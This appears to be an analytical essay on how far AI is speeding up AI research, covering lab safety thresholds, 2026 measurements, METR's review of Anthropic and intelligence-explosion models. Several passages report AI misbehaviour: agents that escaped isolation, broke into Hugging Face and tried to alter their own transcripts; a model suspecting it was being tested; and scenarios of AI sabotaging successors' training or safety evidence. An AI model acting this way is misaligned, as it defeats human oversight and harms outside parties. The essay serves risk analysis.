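In this example, the pace of progress hardly changes for three years, although AI's contribution grows quickly. Progress reaches twice the rate expected without AI in year 3. It does not reach twice its fastest earlier rate until year 6, by which time AI is multiplying progress by nine. A company that waited to observe the doubling required by version 3.4 would lose three years of warning.

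If AI's multiplier had instead stopped at 2x in year 3, actual progress would have fallen to 8.2 units in year 4 and 5.2 in year 6. In that case, Anthropic is right that no runaway acceleration is under way, and a threshold based only on the counterfactual speedup would have raised a false alarm. Actual progress is identical in the two cases for the first three years, so to tell them apart, a company has to estimate how AI's contribution and the background slowdown are each changing. Version 3.4 allows for this, since Anthropic can act on a doubling it expects, but does not require Anthropic to publish the two estimates separately.

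The cause of the slowdown also matters. Ideas can keep getting harder to find for many years, but compute growth can slow only until the company stops adding chips. After that, slowing compute growth can no longer offset further gains from AI, and any increase in the software multiplier will raise the overall pace.

Whether Anthropic's rule is safe also depends on which danger is being considered. If the danger is that new models will arrive faster than people can test them, the observed pace is the right measure. A company that still releases a model every four months gives its testers as much time as before, no matter how much of the research AI now does.

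The counterfactual speedup, which compares a developer's progress with AI to its progress without AI, is more relevant to theft. Google warns that access to a model that accelerates research could significantly help an attacker build more powerful models. If the model doubles the developer's progress by this measure, it may do much the same for a thief, even when the developer's own pace has stayed constant. The thief would probably gain somewhat less, since part of the benefit comes from the developer's workflows.

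A misaligned model could also do harm at a constant pace of AI progress if people relied on it heavily. Anthropic says that AI systems at its research threshold might do much of the work behind its own risk assessments. Systems could take on that much work while only offsetting a slowdown in progress. Anthropic partly covers this danger with a separate threshold for systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could carry out sabotage. That threshold does not depend on the pace of progress, so it would still apply if the acceleration test were tightened. The larger gap is in protection against theft.

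### The speedup of 2024

Epoch AI's capability index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This near doubling happened when AI could do little research by itself.

Automated research probably explains only a small part of the increase. Developers were also buying more compute, and later in 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason through problems step by step before answering. If AI's help with research caused a tenth of the increase, progress without that help would have been 1.81 times the earlier rate instead of 1.9 times, so the counterfactual speedup would be only about 1.05x. Even if AI had caused half of the increase, the speedup would be about 1.3x.

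A company that compared progress only with the years before April 2024 might therefore credit AI with almost doubling its pace, even though AI had contributed very little. The baseline in version 2.1 ended in early 2024, just before the index started to rise faster. On this index, Google might reasonably describe progress as "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but it would still have to show that the use of its models caused the acceleration.

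Under version 3.4, the threshold depends on a difficult judgment about whether AI contributed significantly to the faster period. If Anthropic decides it did not, the period could become the new "fastest rate of extended progress", and progress would then have to reach 3.8 times the pace before April 2024 to meet the threshold. If Anthropic decides it did, it would have to exclude the period and look further back, and twice the older pace might be enough.

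Because the threshold compares progress with what would be expected without AI, the choice of baseline matters less if Anthropic thinks people could have kept up the faster pace unaided. But the gains from reasoning models might have run out, returning progress without AI to its pace before April 2024. In that case, the choice of baseline would determine the result. If compute provides half of progress, software progress would need to be only about 11% faster to raise the overall pace from 1.9 to 2 times the older pace, but three times as fast to raise it to 3.8 times.

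Anthropic could remove much of this ambiguity by naming the model generations that set its baseline. Any cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary, because AI's contribution grew gradually. But a cutoff set in advance would still be better than one chosen later, when the company already knew whether its choice would put it over the threshold.

OpenAI's baseline has a related problem because the pace changed during 2024. If the older pace lasted for the first quarter and the faster one for the rest, the year's average was about 1.7 times the older pace, and OpenAI's threshold of five times that average is about 8.4 times the older pace. If OpenAI instead uses the step from o1 to o3, which came after the change, as its baseline, the threshold is about 9.5 times the older pace.

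The index is also an imperfect measure of either threshold. It tracks the best models from all developers, so it cannot isolate the effect of automation at one company. Its score has no natural unit, so a 90% faster rise need not mean that effective compute grew 90% faster. Anthropic does not name an index or a method of combining test results for its own threshold, so two reviewers who agreed on every benchmark score could still disagree about whether progress had doubled.

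## What measurements in 2026 show

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in 2026 that AI was speeding up their research. Anthropic and OpenAI published figures, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, and Google DeepMind gave no number. The figures are hard to compare because each measures something different. Most measure how much researchers use AI, which is only the first step towards faster progress.

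| Figure | What it counts | Nearest variable in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of merged code: over 80% (Anthropic, May) | Code by author | Part of f, for coding only |
| Code merged per day: 8x (Anthropic, second quarter) | Volume of one kind of output | None directly |
| Output with AI: 4x (Anthropic staff, June) | Employees' own estimates | Labour multiplier |
| Research that Claude "leads": 26% (Anthropic, August) | Tasks that Claude mostly completes under supervision | A rough guide to f |
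| Agent-workdays per human workday: 3.1 (OpenAI, August) | Running time | Quantity of AI labour, whatever its value |
| Growth in benchmark scores: 1.9x (METR on Anthropic, October) | Current pace against the company's past pace | Overall multiplier, from all causes |

### Merged code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems. The share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic published these figures in June, and Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* summarises them.

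Coding is only part of research, so this does not mean that f is 80%. The hypothetical team from earlier spends 28 of its 100 weekly hours writing experiment code, fixing routine bugs and writing tests, and those tasks account for 14% of its pay. If AI did 80% of that work and nothing else, f would be 22% by hours and 11% by value. The team could then do at most 1.3 times as much research going by hours, or 1.1 times going by value, compared with five times if f were 80%.

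In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If people wrote a fifth of it, they were still writing 1.6 times as much code as before. Claude could therefore write a high share of the code without people having handed over any of their old work. Claude may be writing some code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out a labour multiplier from the eightfold increase. Assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025, he found a gain of more than 2x in a researcher's total output with every standard economic model he used. He presents this as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

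The eightfold figure is puzzling under the strict limit. If half of research time went on work other than coding, and extra code could not make up for any of it, a team could at most double its research and would have no use for more than twice as much code. Either the extra code partly replaces other work, as when a team tests many ideas because it cannot tell which is best, or much of it contributes little. One reader of Kwa's post gave an example of the second possibility, in which a team tests more product ideas at lower cost but finds good ones about as often as before.

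According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has already run into one such limit, as human code review became the constraint when Claude produced more code. If *a* is 0.6 and compute provides half of normal progress, overall progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast even if Kwa is right about the 2x. The conversions below use the same two assumptions.

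### The research that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to f because it covers research and development as a whole. It grades work by how independently Claude does it. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt", with people still supervising, according to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August.

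If f were 26% and tasks could not replace one another, the labour multiplier would be at most 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35x. Overall progress would be about 1.1 times as fast.

But the index could be higher or lower than f. People still supervise the tasks that Claude leads and finish parts of them, so Claude does not do all the work in the 26%. The figure also leaves out everything Claude contributes as an assistant to the other 74%. The index is more useful for tracking how close Anthropic is to replacing its research staff, which would require Claude to lead nearly all the work.

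Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If those models overestimate how independently Claude works, the 26% figure is too high. If Anthropic switched to a newer model as the rater between February and August, part of the increase could come from that switch.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a goal its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

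OpenAI did not say in the post whether the intern meets the High threshold for self-improvement in its safety framework. The two descriptions are similar, since High requires a model to help each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A mid-career engineer can usually work alone for a day, which suggests that the intern is less independent. A researcher can run several agents at once, however, which may make up for this.

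By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. If an hour of agent time were worth as much as an hour of a researcher's time, research labour would have risen to 4.1 times its earlier level and AI would be doing 76% of the work.

That reading is almost certainly wrong. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 reflects how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent may spend hours on a failed attempt or duplicate another agent's work. If an agent-workday were worth a tenth of a researcher's, labour would have risen only 1.3-fold.

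Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that most of OpenAI's evidence is about spending. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher by usage used more than $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. These figures show that researchers find agents worth running, but they don't measure how much research the agents produce for that money.

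OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output in all six grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. That share somewhat understates the agents' planning, because a decision takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. Still, it suggests that people keep the work that would be hardest to automate.

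Other signs of faster research are hard to interpret. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of chips had also grown significantly since 2025. Researchers asked for less technical help on an internal channel, and one team stopped holding help sessions, so researchers probably did save time on routine problems. OpenAI warns that the overall pace of progress will probably not rise as fast as these measures.

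### Researchers' own estimates

Employees' estimates of their own gains from AI have grown quickly. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a median gain of 2x and a mean of over 3x among heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, according to a thread by Hjalmar Wijk that the LessWrong user wunan reposted. Wijk suspected the answers were inflated. In Anthropic's survey of 130 employees, published in June 2026, the typical answer was four times as much output. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees with access to the most capable internal model put their gain at around 12x, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

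If these answers were accurate labour multipliers, a 4x multiplier would make overall progress about 1.65 times as fast, and 12x would make it 2.7 times as fast. METR gave the 12x figure very little weight because employees put little effort into answering the informal Slack polls and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

Survey respondents report smaller gains from AI in the value of their work than in its speed. In May, METR (2026) found a median self-reported gain of 3x in speed and 1.4x to 2x in value. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

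Experiments give a still lower figure, though for older tools. In early 2025, METR found that AI made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer on tasks. In a later study using late-2025 tools, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI, a speedup of about 1.2x, and that new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks that late-2025 AI probably did help, and that the true gain could be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from the experiment. These results are a good reason to distrust self-reports, but they don't measure how much the models of late 2026 help researchers inside an AI company.

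### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

The strongest evidence on the pace of AI progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models, and let it interview staff.

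METR used Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index and found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged more broadly that capabilities on well-defined tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and, with great uncertainty, attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

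The two figures can be used to estimate how much the extra help from AI sped Anthropic up. The increase above the old pace is 0.9, and other causes account for a fifth of it. Without the extra help, the pace would have been 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times the old one. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives a speedup of 1.6x from AI, or 1.7x if the observed speedup is rounded to 2x. The true figure would be somewhat higher because AI was already helping before October 2025.

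The threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires progress to be at least twice as fast as would be expected without significant help from AI. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the observed speedup would have to reach about 2.7x to meet that condition. METR's range of 1.3x to 3x is consistent with either meeting or missing the threshold.

METR's comparison period starts at about the time of the industry-wide speedup of 2024, so Anthropic's acceleration came on top of that speedup, which makes the result more impressive. However, METR cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work.

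A speedup of 1.6x from AI would take about 3.7 times the research labour. For that, f would have to be at least 73% under the strict limit, or at least 36% if ρ were −0.5 and AI labour were unlimited. Both figures are above the 26% of work that Claude led in August. This fits what employees told METR, which was that most of the gain came from using AI as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions might soon play a larger role.

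### Anthropic's decisions about its threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out AI R&D-4, the entry-level researcher threshold that it removed from its policy that month. METR reviewed the company's February Risk Report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of the staff survey used in the report, and said the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before automating all of it.

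Anthropic's later decisions took that possibility into account:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 | Well below its human engineers, and improving on the expected trend |
| July | Anthropic's card for Opus 5 | Not close to replacing research staff, and below the acceleration threshold |
| August | Risk Report | Low risk from models as of 15 July |
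| 1 September | Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 | Well below its researchers and engineers, with low risk |
| September | Card for Opus 5.5 | No sustained twofold acceleration due to AI |
| 9 November | Card for Mythos 5.2 | Below the threshold |
| 10 November | Filing to the securities regulator | Threshold met |

METR thought that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by July. It also compared the public August report with a private version and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as writing that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". If the July models did cross the threshold, Anthropic took almost four months to say so.

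Anthropic's published speedup estimates rose during the autumn, from at least 1.5x in the Opus 5.5 card to 1.7x in the later Haiku 5.5 card. METR's estimate of 1.9x was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was one jump, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration became clear from models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and kept for internal use.

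This may explain how Anthropic reached opposite conclusions on consecutive days in November. A system card assesses one model, and Mythos 5.2 by itself might not have doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic based the filing on its overall pace and on models it expected to build, as its policy allows.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, rejects the decision in the card, which came only days after METR's estimate. He describes Anthropic's judgements in these cards as "vibes", saying that the company gathers data, sees the numbers rise and decides whether they are high enough. The criticism is fair for acceleration, since Anthropic had not set its own number for deciding the question. Based on her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR also thought that the threshold had already been crossed.

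Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him promising a report on how fast the company is progressing and where it stands against its policy.

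### Google DeepMind's statement

There is much less public evidence from Google DeepMind. At the end of November, its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement had helped produce the recent leap in its models' capabilities. He said Google would keep human oversight of the process because of concerns about losing control, according to Mathur (2026) in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*.

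His account resembles both parts of Google's acceleration threshold, which are the use of a model in AI development and substantially faster progress as a result. But unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that he did not say in the interview how large the effect was. His statement therefore does not show whether the acceleration was substantial.

The pace of releases is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists three Gemini 4 models that Google released between 10 and 18 November, but these were designed for different uses and prices rather than as successive generations. Google also had more to spend on chips. Its parent company, Alphabet, expected to invest around $205 billion in 2026, up from the $190 billion it had planned before July. Extra computing power could have produced some of the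 gains that Kavukcuoglu attributes to AI.

### Research with little human help

The replacement thresholds depend on whether AI can do research without people, and the evidence on this is mixed. Anthropic had AI agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had made modest progress on it in about a week. The agents worked for more than 800 hours in total and came close to solving it, but people had chosen the problem.

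OpenAI's data on its researchers' everyday tasks are less favourable. Agents generally succeeded more often in July than in January, but they still needed significant human steering, especially on complex tasks.

These results may already be out of date, since TecAdmin reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Up to August, agents at OpenAI did far more coding, troubleshooting and monitoring of runs than high-level planning. An AI with those strengths could do a great deal to help meet an acceleration threshold and still be far from meeting Anthropic's staff condition.

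Standard tests have become less useful for measuring how far models are from the thresholds. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost no room left to improve 15 months later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it could handle tasks that take people that long. This is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. In June, METR described its time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

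Outsiders without internal data mostly found less acceleration. In May, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. Naam later read OpenAI's charts as showing that the length of research tasks AI could reliably complete grew slowly between June and October, which is also hard to reconcile with rapid automation at OpenAI. The rise in agents' success rates there does not contradict him, because a model can become more reliable at short tasks without becoming able to complete much longer ones.

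METR's estimate is stronger evidence about Anthropic than either of the other two, because METR saw the unreleased models. It may not apply to OpenAI or Google, because the three companies use different models in different ways. Neither OpenAI nor Google has published a comparable estimate of its overall pace.

### Who checks the measurements

Gear Live complains that OpenAI set the goal for its research intern, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. The GPT-5.5 system card had earlier drawn similar criticism because self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator. OpenAI has responded partly by describing its methods and arguing that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Such a law would let outsiders compare companies, but each company would still be grading itself unless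 the law also required independent checks. In September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to host outside evaluators, according to the news agency ANI.

Anthropic has allowed more outside scrutiny. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The model voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

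METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Its November assessment is the only independent estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress at one of the three developers. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other companies move faster. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check and said publishing a roadmap for others would have increased the risks METR was worried about.

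That is a reasonable case for withholding research methods, but a weaker one for withholding the size of the effect. KSL reports that the redactions also limited METR's ability to give more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Anthropic could let a second group of reviewers examine the same private data, which would test METR's judgement without giving competitors the methods.

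## How fast progress could run once research is automated

Davidson's median estimate is that AI will take about three years to go from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them. The speed of progress after that depends on whether each software improvement makes the next one come sooner. This matters for safety frameworks because speed is one of the dangers the research thresholds are meant to address. The others, theft or misuse of a model and sabotage by AI inside the developer, can arise before AI has taken over all the research.

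### Three dangers on the path to automation

A model that can do AI research would be valuable to anyone who stole or misused it. At its research threshold, Anthropic is concerned about users backed by the most capable states and about malicious insiders, including a company's own chief executive. How early this danger arises depends on who steals the model. A rival company with its own researchers could benefit from a model that does half the research work. A group with plenty of chips but no expertise would gain much less until AI can do nearly all of that work, because the group has nobody to do the rest.

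Sabotage depends on what AI systems can access inside a company, so it does not require full automation. Anthropic's separate threshold for sabotage applies to heavily used systems with a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Such systems could interfere with their successors' training or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

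*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when people still directed the research. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The agents attacked another company, but agents that can evade isolation and alter records could also do damage inside a developer.

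One reason both OpenAI and Anthropic give for their thresholds is the danger that new capabilities will arrive faster than people can test and oversee them. This danger starts to grow once AI noticeably speeds up progress, and it could become much worse after full automation. Some defences would speed up too, especially in cybersecurity, but others would not. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one recipient at a time.

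### The condition for a software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is software progress that keeps accelerating on fixed hardware because AI does the research. Better software speeds progress up by letting the same chips run more AI researchers, but new ideas become harder to find, which slows it down. Economists express the balance between these effects as the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input (all the research done so far) doubles once.

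If r is 1, cumulative research must double for software efficiency to double. A field that has accumulated 100 researcher-years needs another 100 for the first doubling and another 200 for the second. In general, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling of efficiency, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.

After full automation, the AI workforce grows with the software. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and they get through the work twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives:

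time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1 and more time if r is below 1, even with AI doing all the research. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the previous one | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 87 months | About 320 months |
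| 1 | Equally long | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2 months | 38 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 8 days | 20 months |

For r = 1.2, ten doublings take 6 × (1 − 0.89^10)/(1 − 0.89), or about 38 months with the unrounded ratio, and make software about 1,000 times as efficient. In Anthropic's example, where effective compute normally grows 9x a year, a gain of that size also takes about 38 months. Software progress alone would therefore average no faster than the normal pace of compute and software combined, although it would be much faster by the end. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, but whether it accelerates dramatically also depends on how quickly the first doublings come.

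The formula cannot hold forever, because at r = 1.2 it implies infinitely many doublings within 55 months. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits.

### Estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that the returns to software research, r, could be high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation. Chan and colleagues rely mainly on later estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

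Chan and colleagues calculate that, if the central estimates are right, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Their calculation also includes the exponent *a* from earlier, which allows the pace of software progress to respond more or less than proportionally to research labour. Each doubling then takes 2^(a × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. A lower *a* makes any acceleration more gradual, but progress still accelerates only if r exceeds 1.

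With an *a* of 1.40 and an *r* of about 1.39, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and the pace is then more than ten times what it was at the start.

The weak point is the value of 1.40 for *a*, which implies that doubling the research staff would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although the same paper lists duplicated effort as something that slows research. If r stays the same but *a* is 1, the tenfold increase takes nearly two years. If *a* is 0.6, the value used earlier for research on a limited supply of chips, it takes about three years. The calculation is conservative in one respect, though, because it starts from today's pace and assumes no jump when AI takes over the research.

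Chan and colleagues give several reasons why estimates of r could be wrong. The historical data come from a period when developers were rapidly adding chips, so some gains credited to better ideas may have come from more compute, which would make r too high for a world of fixed hardware. Other problems could make r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and they may undercount the value of greater ability, since even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

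The data also track how much compute it takes to *train* a model of a given ability, while the size of an AI workforce depends on how much it takes to *run* one. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting published researchers, which could bias the estimate of r in either direction. These problems make it hard to say with confidence that r is above 1, but they give no strong reason to think it is far below 1.

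### How fast it starts and how far it can go

The first doublings could come quickly because a developer could run a very large AI workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of research tests, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, within an estimated range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

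Suppose a developer has 2,000 researchers and adds 2 million AI researchers, the low end of that range. Its research labour would grow about 1,000-fold. Software would then improve about 9 times as fast with the headcount exponent of 0.32 implied by Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures, or about 63 times as fast with an *a* of 0.6. But the company also needs its chips to serve customers. If it could spare only a tenth of them for AI researchers, software would improve about 4 or 16 times as fast, respectively.

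Even 4x could compress several years of progress into one. The next table shows the software multiplier a developer would need at the moment of full automation, assuming algorithms normally become 3 times as efficient each year and provide half of total progress. As in the first table, *a* is 1.

| r | Multiplier needed for 3 years' total progress in one | Multiplier needed for 10 years' total progress in one |
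|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.7 | 29x | About 22,000x |
| 1 | 6x | 20x |
| 1.2 | 3.9x | 5.6x |
| 2 | 2.1x | 2.2x |

If r stays well above 1, a developer that starts fast enough to make three years' progress in a year is almost fast enough to make ten, because most of the gain comes in the last few months of the year. If r is below 1, a developer cannot make ten years' progress in one.

Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. As in the table, a year of progress means the amount that compute and software together have recently produced in a year, but the estimates assume that software improvements alone produce it. Progress would be faster if developers were also adding chips.

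If r stayed at 1.2, the large difference between 60% and 20% would be surprising, since the table shows that the two outcomes would need similar starting speeds. Forethought's model also includes diminishing returns to running many researchers in parallel, and a limit on how efficient software can become. The limit matters more for ten years' progress, which at 9x a year would make software more than 3 billion times as efficient.

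That limit is the least certain part of the model. Davidson and Houlden interviewed people about how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the human brain and asked others to review the answers. In a reply to readers, one of them called these estimates especially speculative and accepted that the range should be much wider, which would raise the probability of a very large explosion. They also describe the model as basic and put little faith in its exact numbers. The 60% is best read as a judgement that, if research is fully automated, several years' progress in one year is more likely than not.

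### Whether experiments would run short of chips

The strongest argument against a software intelligence explosion is that millions of AI researchers would still share a fixed supply of chips for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. If a developer with that split gave up final training runs entirely, it would have only about 1.11 times as much compute for experiments and other work.

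How much scarce compute slows progress depends on how well researchers can make up for it, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are good enough substitutes that abundant labour can keep progress going. If σ is close to 0, progress needs both in nearly fixed proportions, so extra researchers add little without extra compute.

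In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, for leading AI companies from changes in the relative prices of the two over time. Two versions of their model gave opposite results. The first counts all research compute alike and finds that labour and compute are strong substitutes. The second assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs, and its estimate of σ is about 0.

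Better algorithms do not remove the bottleneck in the second version. If software becomes twice as efficient, an experiment of a given size needs half as much compute. But the developer can now also train a model with twice the effective compute, and to learn what works for that model, the developer needs experiments twice as large. The number of useful experiments it can run therefore stays the same, no matter how many AI researchers it has.

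The disagreement therefore depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. Researchers already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and Chan and colleagues suggest that more research could improve their methods. AI researchers could also look for approaches that need less compute or improvements that need no experiments. These replies are plausible, but nobody has shown that small experiments are reliable enough to support a thousandfold improvement in software.

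Some evidence suggests that the benefit of better algorithms may depend on growth in compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and co-authors that algorithms for a model's main training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Many past advances therefore helped mainly because developers were also adding chips. Cunningham and colleagues write an extreme version of this as C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic quality and T is compute. If A and T are both 100, doubling A alone does not change C.

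The same paper offers a less discouraging explanation. Developers expected to have more chips each year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work best at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well on the chips they have. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from the historical record because research staff and compute grew together.

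Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu had already warned that their data on research compute and wages were limited. A company could get better evidence by randomly assigning its teams different amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Until companies publish such figures, the compute bottleneck is a serious reason to doubt the fastest forecasts, but it does not rule them out.

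### Tasks left to people and slow training runs

Progress could start accelerating before AI does all the research, as long as the share left to people keeps shrinking quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as raising both efficiency, which produces more AI research from the same chips, and capability, which reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

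In the strict case, where tasks cannot replace one another, only a fall in people's share can raise the labour multiplier once AI labour is plentiful. If people's share halves with each doubling of software, from 20% to 10% to 5%, the limit on the multiplier doubles each time, from 5x to 10x to 20x, and progress accelerates exactly as it would under full automation. If the share shrinks by only 29% with each doubling, the limit grows 1.4-fold, and at r = 1.2 each doubling would take 1.26 times as long as the last. At the same r, progress can therefore speed up or slow down, depending on how fast AI learns the remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues say that there are no good data on which tasks those will be.

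Training runs also limit the speed of progress, because the largest can take three months or more. If every doubling had to wait for a three-month run, the ten doublings in the first table would take about 40 months at r = 1.2 and 34 months at r = 2, instead of 38 and 20. The value of r would then matter much less than the length of a training run.

A developer could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one. More efficient training would also shorten the training run needed to reach a given ability. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. The delay would be useful for safety frameworks because a developer can test a model before using it to build the next one. Repeated small updates would leave fewer natural points at which to stop and test.

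### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human staff and training compute. This is a stricter condition than a doubling in pace, because a company can double its pace with AI while still depending on new staff and chips each year. Before research is fully automated, developers can begin to assess whether progress meets this condition.

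Their condition multiplies three quantities:

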